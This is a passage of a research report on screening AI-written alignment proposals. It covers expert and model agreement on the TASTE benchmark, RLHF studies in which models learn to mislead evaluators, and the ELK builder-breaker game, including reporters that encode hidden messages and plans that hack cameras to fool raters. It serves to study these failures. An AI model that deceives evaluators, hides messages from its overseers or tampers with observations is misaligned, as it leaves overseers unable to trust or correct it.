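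With these numbers, staged funding is the best choice when *p* is between about 7% and 36%. Above that range, the pilot loses more by rejecting good projects than it saves on bad ones, so the funder should pay for the whole project at once. This would apply to proposals that had passed two independent screens, where *p* is 57%. Below the range, even the pilot isn't worth funding, which rules out the pool whose authors had learned to please the screen, where *p* is 5%.

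The pilot must also catch errors that the first screen missed. If it checks much the same things as the screen and passes 75% of the remaining unsound proposals, the staged plan loses about 1.5 person-months at *p* = 14%, which is worse than funding the project outright.

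## How well experts and models judge written proposals

Reviewers of alignment proposals seldom find out whether they were right, but researchers can measure whether reviewers agree with each other. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark, TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), on this agreement. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience judged 135 proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, four to each question.

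The four researchers gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one that a full-time alignment researcher might have had. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They were told to ignore flaws that a team could easily fix, such as the choice of dataset, and to judge the idea itself rather than how closely it answered the question. After scoring alone, they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

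### How often researchers agree

Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each researcher could still have been right about 62% of the time. If each independently picks the better proposal with probability *a*, two of them agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², since they also agree when both are wrong. This equals 53% when *a* is about 62%. If the researchers share some of their errors, *a* must be lower, because shared errors raise agreement.

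Discussion did not raise agreement across all judgements, which was 49% afterwards. But where a researcher was strongly confident, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Agreement was always measured against the other pair, so partners persuading each other can't explain the rise. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests that discussion adds something that averaging does not. Still, the 68% rests on about 60 comparisons and was the highest of six combinations of confidence and timing, so part of the rise may be luck.

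Transcripts of the discussions suggest which disagreements talking can resolve. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can clear these up. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. For example, one researcher liked a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable side effects, because it was a simple first step, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. By the end they understood each other's reasons and still ranked the proposals differently.

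Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. 166 pairs met these criteria, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues then estimated how well other researchers would do. For each proposal, they drew a score from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first one, and checked whether the scores came out in the same order. They did 77% of the time, based on the 85 pairs that did not always end in ties. This figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if different pairs had been removed to meet the cap. Baig and colleagues also report 83% for a more usual comparison, which uses only researchers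 who scored both proposals, but it covers just 50 pairs.

All these figures come from clear-cut choices. On unfiltered pairs, the researchers agreed only about half the time. Two of the ten researchers also supplied 65 of the 92 correct answers, so the benchmark reflects their taste more than the field's.

### How well models match the researchers

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave each model every pair in both orders, with and without the original question, and averaged its answers. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both are among the best models on general tests of agentic work. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals, scored 45%.

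With only 92 pairs, each score has an interval of about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. If nineteen judges tossed coins for every pair, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one scored 60%. Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, when it could see those questions.

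On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, however, Fable 5 scored 31% when shown the question, while held-out researchers scored 82%. One cause seems to be that models favor proposals for following the question, even though they had the same instructions as the researchers. A classifier labeled 42% of the models' explanations on same-question pairs as driven by this consideration, compared with 5% on the others. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points across five models. But it raised Fable 5 only to 47%, so seeing the question can't be the only cause. This weakness matters for screening because a developer who asks for eighty answers to one question has to choose among proposals that all answer it.

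Many models' judgments also change when the two proposals swap places. Qwen3.7-Max shifted its stated probability by an average of 25 points. Some of that was inconsistency, since its answer moved by 16 points on a repeat run in the same order. Fable 5 moved by only about 4 points in either case. Averaging over both orders cancels a preference for the first or second position, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

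Models may also be judging proposals by the wrong criteria. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) and weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgements of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) and hardly at all with the models' own. So the models could detect something the researchers valued, but gave it little weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar pattern, in which AI reviews of papers focused on technical validity and neglected novelty compared with expert reviews.

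Giving models examples of the researchers' scores and comments had mixed effects. With examples and the scoring instructions, Kimi K3 reached 66%, but Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' explanations were often based on which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Learning those preferences may help a model predict that researcher's scores without making it better at judging proposals.

The researchers in the benchmark knew that a model had written everything they read. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues tested reviewers who weren't told. They picked two proposals from 40 that an earlier AI system had written and entered them in a real selection meeting for Anthropic's fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that they were AI-written. Baig and colleagues think the first placed as high as it did partly because reviewers had little time and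 partly because models can write good proposals. Two proposals are too few to tell how much each explanation contributes.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

TASTE cannot show whether the researchers' preferences were right. If they preferred the worse proposal in 10% of comparisons, a judge that always picked the better one would score 90%, while a model that matched all their preferences, including the mistaken ones, would score 100%. Someone would have to carry out the proposed research to find out whether the preferences predict its results.

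Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out natural language processing ideas that experts had rated in an earlier study. Those experts did not know which ideas came from human researchers and which from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they rated the AI ideas as more novel and more exciting. Each of 43 researchers received one idea at random from a topic they knew, 19 of them human and 24 AI-generated. The researchers spent about 100 hours each on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

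The table gives the average scores, out of 10, before and after the work. The first "effectiveness" score was a prediction, and the second took the results into account.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

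The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. Their lead is significant on most measures if each review counts as independent evidence, but reviews of the same project are not independent. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant, so the safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their early advantage.

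A screen has to pick out individual ideas, and the correlation between an idea's early and late scores was weak in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Both sets of scores are noisy, which would weaken the correlation even if reviewers had some skill. The early reviewers look quite good at judging human ideas on average, since the average scores for those ideas barely changed except on the overall measure.

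Comments from the two rounds help to explain the fall. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work and judged the paper on that basis, though one admitted that everything depended on the experiments. Nearly all the reviewers who saw results considered them. They also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that would not generalise. The earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these problems, although some were visible in the proposals. A funder could ask reviewers for separate estimates of the chance that a method works and its value if it does, which would at least stop them from assuming success.

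Changes made during the work explain little of the gap. Six AI ideas had called for people to evaluate the output, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. This removed part of what had made at least one of the ideas exciting. When Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea, but reviewers rated code quality and faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both groups.

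This is much better evidence than agreement, but it comes from an easier problem. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, only six concerned safety, and everyone knew how to measure success within three months. The ideas also came from a model that is now old. A reviewer's opinion of a four-page paper is also not the same as the long-term value of the research. For proposals about models that don't exist yet, nobody could run even this second round of review.

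*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated economics research was 2.2 standard deviations below human research in the quality of its ideas and 0.9 below in their execution. So AI ideas do not look deceptively good on paper in every field.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had AI agents carry out the ideas, which makes it practical to try many more of them. Its tasks had numerical measures of success. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 executed 84% of its own ideas, while GPT-5 executed only 42% of the same ideas. An idea can therefore fail because of who carried it out, and a funder who relies on one agent's attempts might reject many sound proposals. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) studies how to improve ideas before anyone tests them. It uses a panel of models to judge the results, but treats their verdict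 only as a robustness check, not a replacement for experts or experiments.

### What training for approval does to reviewers

Reviewers could do worse than any of these figures suggest if developers train a model to win their approval. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues used this kind of training on small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

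Training raised the share of answers that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but hardly changed how many were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two versions of the story task, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that the evaluators wrote, even when they failed more of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the extra mistakes in programming.

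This result is now much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut each story from thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. They estimate that this left the model without the information it needed for about 87% of the questions. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

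Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. They object that the experiment does not show how strong the effect is in ordinary training, where developers would try to give the model and its judge enough information.

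Judges of alignment proposals often can't get enough information. Someone assessing a plan to control a future model lacks the facts that would settle the matter, much like the reward model that was not given the story. This missing information makes the experiment a poor test of ordinary training but may make it a closer analogy for screening. However, missing information did not always lead to deception. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose.

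*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test in which the model acts as a marketplace assistant, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to give a false impression). These habits could plausibly appear in research proposals, but no experiment here measured how training a model for approval affects reviewers of its proposals.

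Expert attention is scarce, so developers have a reason to try such training anyway. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used about 300 real project proposals to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for the first experiment in an alignment project. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the expert. When Haiku trained against its own unaided judgement, Opus's scores for the plans rose at first and then fell, even as Haiku's own scores for them kept rising. Stopping before the fall captured 39% of the gain from training directly on Opus's scores.

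The best method was to train the Haiku judge to reproduce the expert's written assessments, and to update it with new ones as the plans changed. This achieved the full gain with about a tenth as many expert assessments. Written reasons seem to matter, because in a parallel experiment on short stories, a judge trained only on the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update. Even with the reduced number of assessments, the method started with 3,000 for experiment plans. TASTE's researchers took about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. At that pace, the initial set alone would take about 500 hours of expert time.

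Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified substitute for a human expert. Opus 4.5 matched the researchers' preferences on only 54% of TASTE's pairs. Grading an experiment plan is a different task and may well be easier. Still, a higher score from Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that a researcher would prefer the plan, and even weaker evidence that the experiment would work.

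## Searching for counterexamples: the builder-breaker method

In the builder-breaker method, a builder proposes a scheme and a breaker has to describe a specific case in which it would fail. Reviewers, by contrast, can give a proposal a low score without saying how it would go wrong. Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes the method as a routine for one person, who thinks of a plausible alignment algorithm, looks for a plausible story about how it fails, and then revises the algorithm.

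Christiano worries most about *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects a method if it is uncompetitive, meaning developers who used it would fall well behind those who didn't. He adds detail to each failure story to see whether it still makes sense or contradicts something he knows about the world. If it holds up, he goes back to the algorithm. The story doesn't have to be likely. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how compelling a story had to be, Christiano answered that he treats one as plausible until someone proves otherwise.

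### Three methods and their failure stories

Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. A model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for plans whose videos people would rate highly.

In the failure story, the first model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that people can't see, then use it to hack the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real future, so the search picks one of these plans. In Christiano's more concrete version, the system changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole nobody understands, and sends a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. He thought this kind of failure would probably happen eventually, though it was far from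 certain, and that was enough for him to look for another method.

*Iterated amplification* gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. In the counterexample, training searched through a vast number of possible models of the physical world and kept one that predicted the videos well. The assistants can't repeat that search or split it into pieces small enough to share out. The model may therefore be able to predict what code is running on an off-camera computer, while the assistants can't access that prediction. A developer who refuses to use the model becomes uncompetitive, and one who uses it still risks choosing a plan that hacks the cameras.

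*Imitative generalization* searches only among models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help. It looks for one that seems plausible and lets the person predict the videos, in the hope that the person can also use it to tell whether someone has hacked a camera. In Christiano's first story against this method, an exotic one, the best model simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data straight off the simulated computer that stores it. The model doesn't specify which atoms make up a person or a camera, because that would make it more complicated without improving its predictions.

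He then noticed that the story was inconsistent. The simulated world would have to include the computer running the simulation, and no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. He withdrew the story but soon repaired it. A real system would have to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but those shortcuts could still use concepts unfamiliar to people, and the search would again have no reason to include the link to human concepts. After more thought, he decided that this could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the method.

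If Christiano can't find a failure story for a precise algorithm, the next step is to build it and see how it works. If every algorithm fails, he looks for a general reason why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the routine into a game between a builder and a breaker. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows but people can't see. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the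 diamond while the camera still shows it. The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering to forecast that video correctly. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases, and nobody knows which one training would produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, so it reports the theft. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it reports that the diamond is safe. The two disagree only when the video has fooled people, and the developers can't label those cases correctly.

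To win a round, the breaker must describe a case in which the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. Either side can leave out details but should be able to supply them if asked.

### Breaking a proposal twice

After publishing the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions in early 2022. ARC's *ELK prize results* shows how several rounds of the game went.

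One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary. If the camera shows the same video whether or not the diamond is there, the human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while the direct translator does not. But a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers would then vary without reflecting what had happened.

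A better idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, a second model reads the reporter's answers and guesses the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets more reward when the guess is good. Honest answers should help because they describe what the predictor has worked out. Random answers would be hard for the second model to decode, especially if it had limited computing power.

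Hidden coding breaks this proposal. The reporter can pass information to the second model through its choice of words without changing the meaning people read. It can also use its answers as a code wherever people don't know the truth. Such a code can convey more information than honest answers. If the true answer to a question is "yes" nine times out of ten, an honest answer carries about 0.47 bits of information on average, whereas a yes or no chosen as a signal can carry a full bit.

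Contestants fixed this in two main ways. They stripped out the wording or asked only questions with a few possible answers, which left little room for hidden messages. They also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so the reporter couldn't generate each one separately. It would have to encode its message in a complete, coherent account of the world, which might take far more computation.

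ARC's next counterexample was a reporter that does this. What people can see leaves many facts open, and the reporter can encode its message in how it fills them in. In an extreme case, it could use its answers about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which are unrelated to its other answers. Developers could avoid such irrelevant questions. But when tampering is possible, people may not be able to tell whether it has happened, so the reporter could use even its answer about tampering as part of the code. ARC acknowledged that this encoding might take too much computation to be practical. The counterexample assumes that it is practical in some cases, which ARC considered a substantial extra assumption.

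### The contest as a screen

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of the world that made the problem hard. For example, the predictor's model of the world might be far larger than the human one, and tampering might leave no trace that people could find. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample listed so far, so the breaker would need something new to defeat it. If ARC posted another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too.

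ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 of them (about 16%) prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Proposals to help a second AI won a prize if breaking them required a harder version of hidden coding, but only an honourable mention if a simple version was enough.

ARC could group about 90% of the entries into families that shared counterexamples. This makes the method attractive for screening large numbers of AI-written proposals, because one counterexample can rule out a whole family, whereas reviewers have to score each proposal separately. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they were more similar than ARC had expected. Proposals from copies of one model might well be more similar still.

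ARC published counterexamples even to the winning families of proposals, so a prize did not mean that a proposal solved the problem. The lack of a prize was not a reliable sign that an idea had little value, either. ARC admitted that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct its mistakes. For instance, some entries penalised the reporter for reading too much of the predictor's state. It was unclear whether they qualified, because the counterexample to them had the same structure as one on the list but was not technically the same.

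Old counterexamples can also help to screen new proposals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that the model might draw on its knowledge of an ideal evaluator when people use it. One family of proposals in the contest similarly trained a model on increasingly careful human judgements so that it might extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the model might learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but can still be fooled by tampering. Labelling each judgement with its quality might prevent this, but the model could then behave badly when given a label that could never have appeared in its training data, and "ideal" may be such a label. The new method could still work well on current models, but anyone claiming that it would work on every model should answer this objection.

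### What survival proves

One valid counterexample refutes the claim that a method always works. Surviving a search for counterexamples proves much less, because a weak breaker can miss flaws. In the earlier invented pool, only 2% of proposals are sound. Even if the breaker never rejected a sound proposal, it would have to find flaws in about 98% of the unsound ones before a survivor was more likely to be sound than not. Even for a successful algorithm, Christiano hoped at best for convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break it, and did not expect a proof of safety.

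Occasionally a failure story leads to a theorem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove one about the human simulator. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, a model could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's label. The two differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy may produce a model that imitates the evaluator, even if the feedback in training was perfect, when the strategy relies on that feedback and does not distinguish between models that behave equally well during training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, they show that every model that performs optimally under all conditions will be an imitator.

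For error-free feedback, the theorem shows only that a strategy may fail, not that it probably will. Training tends to favour some solutions over others that perform equally well, and nobody knows whether it would favour honesty. The theorem also assumes that the model and its developers use the same variables to describe the world, so it does not cover the mismatch of concepts behind ARC's counterexamples. A screener can still use it to check whether a proposal gives a specific reason why training would favour an honest model over an equally successful imitator. That reason might come from the model's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search, a method published in 2022, examines this activity for signs of what a model knows.

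### Does the worst case reject too much?

This standard could rule out methods that would work well in practice. Christiano's stories involve neural networks that simulate physics at a low level or reason from a fixed set of axioms, and he agrees that real networks won't be so simple. But he thinks powerful models will probably still do some things that resemble this kind of reasoning. He also hasn't seen an alignment method that works *because* a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on messy reasoning. Christiano and colleagues add that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to develop another.

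This is a good reason to worry about a method that fails the worst-case test, but it doesn't always justify rejecting the method. If a proposal is meant only to make next year's language models more honest, a story about a very different kind of AI doesn't refute it. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted researchers to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

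Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a probabilistic version of the game. The builder argues that a method will probably work, and must give explicit reasons for dismissing any counterexample as too unlikely. Suppose the builder's argument requires at least one of ten coins to land heads. The breaker can object that there is about a 0.1% chance they all land tails, which may be too risky if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, that chance would be too small to matter. The breaker can also argue that one unlikely way to fail suggests many similar ones. If there are a hundred independent ways to fail, each with a 0.1% chance, there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one happens.

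Demski also suggests asking how many assumptions could be false without destroying the case for safety. Suppose a plan has three assumptions and three separate arguments, each relying on a different pair of them. If any one assumption fails, one argument will still stand. He thinks of the two players as partners who guard against different errors. The breaker tries to prevent false positives, and the builder tries to prevent false negatives.

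Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. In his example, developers take a network trained on human data and reward it for approaching a diamond. A breaker points out that the network might come to care about its feedback instead of diamonds, and the players conclude that simple reinforcement learning won't work. Turner preferred to find out which training conditions make this happen, and he believed that experiments on current networks could narrow down the answer.

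Demski replied that the builder can make this argument, or can run the experiment as the next move in the game. Turner agreed that his complaint was about the way he had seen people play it. But Demski remained sceptical of such experiments because he didn't see how to generalise confidently from today's networks to much more capable ones. It makes sense for a funder to ask how much of the counterexample a cheap experiment could test. If it could test the main assumption, a pilot study is a better response than rejection.

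### Can AI play the breaker?

In early 2025, AI models were poor breakers even when a computer could check their counterexamples. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave five models 324 faulty solutions to programming problems and asked for an input that would make each one fail. A script checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules and compared the faulty program's output with a correct program's. The best model succeeded about 9% of the time, although its rating suggested that it could solve almost half of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution hardly helped.

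The test was deliberately hard. The typical faulty program had passed 17 test cases before failing one, and the team removed any program that a minute of automatically generated tests could break. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that checking is always easier than producing, since these models were apparently better at writing correct programs than at finding faults in incorrect ones.

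Results from 2026 look more promising, though the tasks are different. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro on 200 conjectures, each from a different randomly chosen mathematics paper. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of them and proofs of another 55. Language models reviewed these answers and upheld 84%, but no human expert verified them, and the reviewers may have made some of the same errors as the solvers. The answers also varied widely in their mathematical contribution. Some counterexamples to alignment proposals might likewise only expose careless wording that the author could easily fix.

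The approach in *Learning to Disprove* (2026) relies less on a reviewer's judgement. One model suggests a counterexample in ordinary language, and another writes a proof of it in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Training improved both models. A persuasive but invalid proof will not pass the check, although someone still has to make sure the formal statement matches the original claim.

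None of these experiments asked a model to break an alignment proposal, and such attempts would be harder to score. Sinha and colleagues define a counterexample as an input that meets all of a claim's conditions but makes its conclusion false. For a programming problem, a computer can check both parts. For a failure story, someone has to judge whether the events could happen and whether they would amount to egregious misalignment. An AI breaker could write these stories as easily as other agents write proposals, and a story with a hidden contradiction could lead people to reject a sound proposal. Christiano quickly found the contradiction in his atom-by-atom story, but he knows the subject well and was looking for one.

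AI breakers could start with work that is easier to check. ARC recommends a very general strategy for breakers: imagine a model that does exactly what its training rewards, then ask what could go wrong. An AI breaker could apply this strategy to thousands of proposals, or compare each one with a list of known counterexamples, and a person would then check whether the suggested failure story fits the proposal. Christiano notes that researchers can specify some failure stories completely in a toy setting. For example, an AI breaker could train a small reporter to help a second model in a simulated world where the true answers are available, and a program could measure whether the reporter learned to use a hidden code. If it did, the builder could no longer claim that this was impossible, but people would still have to judge whether a much larger model would learn to do the same.

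## Using AI critics to find flaws

A critic reads a proposal and names specific flaws in it. A person or a second model then checks each claimed flaw instead of judging the whole proposal. The critic's job is easier than the breaker's because it can point out a single error, such as a third step that doesn't follow from the second, without having to explain in full how the scheme would fail.

Claude Opus 4.6's scaffold proposal, for example, compares attackers who have only the specification with attackers who have the scaffold's exact settings. Suppose a critic objected that the two conditions barely differ because the specification already lists most of those settings. Someone could check this in a few minutes by comparing the two documents, without knowing much about AI control. If the objection is right, the experiment is flawed, however good the rest of the proposal is.

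Critique saves much less work when the flaw isn't in a particular step. A critic might object that the scaffold study is irrelevant because companies will hide their monitors anyway. To check that objection, a reviewer has to make the same judgement that the critique was supposed to replace. If the proposal frames the problem wrongly, its conclusion may be useless even though every step is valid. If both the author and the critic overlook a consideration, the reviewer has no objection about it to check.

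A critic that raises too many objections can also create more work than it saves. TASTE's researchers could judge a whole proposal in about ten minutes, so if each objection takes two minutes to check, checking more than five takes longer than judging the proposal directly.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people notice more flaws. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in computer code. Its researchers found that pushing the critic to report more real bugs also made it invent more bugs, a trade-off that still matters for critics.

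### How many errors critics find

Researchers usually test critics by planting errors in real papers, so they know which errors a critic should find. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the critic reports, and precision is the share of its objections that are correct.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had models plant 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. Twelve AI reviewers read both the flawed and clean copies, and the clean copies showed how often they raised false objections. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including faulty reasoning and badly designed experiments. Litvak (2026), in *How Well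 Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 and also had people check every objection its critic raised to 60 published AI papers.

| Study | Errors to find | Best recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 | 60% | 83% confirmed by people |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors planted in 24 papers | 72% | Not measured |
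| Litvak | 100 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 97% not clearly false |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | 87% not clearly false |

An earlier benchmark gave much worse results. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), OpenAI's o3 found 21% of the annotated errors, and only 6% of its objections matched one. The 6% figure may understate o3's precision, because the benchmark counted every objection missing from the answer key as false, even if it was right.

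The share of errors an AI critic finds depends heavily on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37% and that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 29% to 61%. Claude Code had the same tools in both cases, but it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers and mathematics when given the detailed instructions and wrote none when given the one-sentence request.

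Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code never fetched a cited paper to check whether it supported the claim. In astrophysics, it caught 27% of the citation errors, while the team's own system, Skepthical, which is required to read the cited papers, caught 47%. Requiring Skepthical to read them gave it no advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training data already covered that literature well.

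All these figures probably overstate how well critics would screen research directions. Zubeldia and colleagues left out significance, novelty and missing controls because these have no clear answer key. Litvak did plant some omissions by deleting text. Together, his systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. In one paper he had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged the possibility of unreported measures.

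Human reviewers pay more attention than AI critics to novelty and to the paper as a whole. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of three AI systems with those of the original human reviewers, people had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those on these two subjects. An AI critic can therefore take over a good deal of technical checking, but a person would still need to judge whether an alignment project is worth doing.

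### Invented and trivial flaws

The critic in *To Err Is Human* raised 316 objections, of which 53 were wrong, an average of about 0.9 wrong objections per paper. If wrong objections were spread randomly across papers, nearly 60% of flawless papers would receive at least one. A funder who rejected every proposal that drew an objection would therefore lose most of the sound ones. Many of the correct objections were minor. The human checkers judged that only 86 of the 316 identified substantive mistakes, so they had to read nearly four objections, on average, to find one that did.

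Simply asking a weaker model whether a paper is wrong can be useless. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models flagged most of the published articles they read as containing "clear errors", and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them. The number of errors flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal.

An AI critic's mathematical objections deserve more suspicion than its general ones. Zubeldia and colleagues judged 3% of general objections false, compared with 30% of the mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine learning papers. However, they used Skepthical's own mathematics checker as the judge, and it may have made mistakes too.

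Authors are not reliable judges of objections to their own proposals. Nguyen and colleagues put a review system online and examined the 283 comments that users disliked. A model attributed 22% of the dislikes to authors dismissing a correct point. It attributed 39% to false objections, 17% to trivial ones and 15% to unreasonable demands for detail.

A critic that invents some flaws can still be useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers raised significant points more often than the human reviewers, but were correct less often. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported points, compared with 48% for the best-rated human review.

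### Reviewers who object and accept anyway

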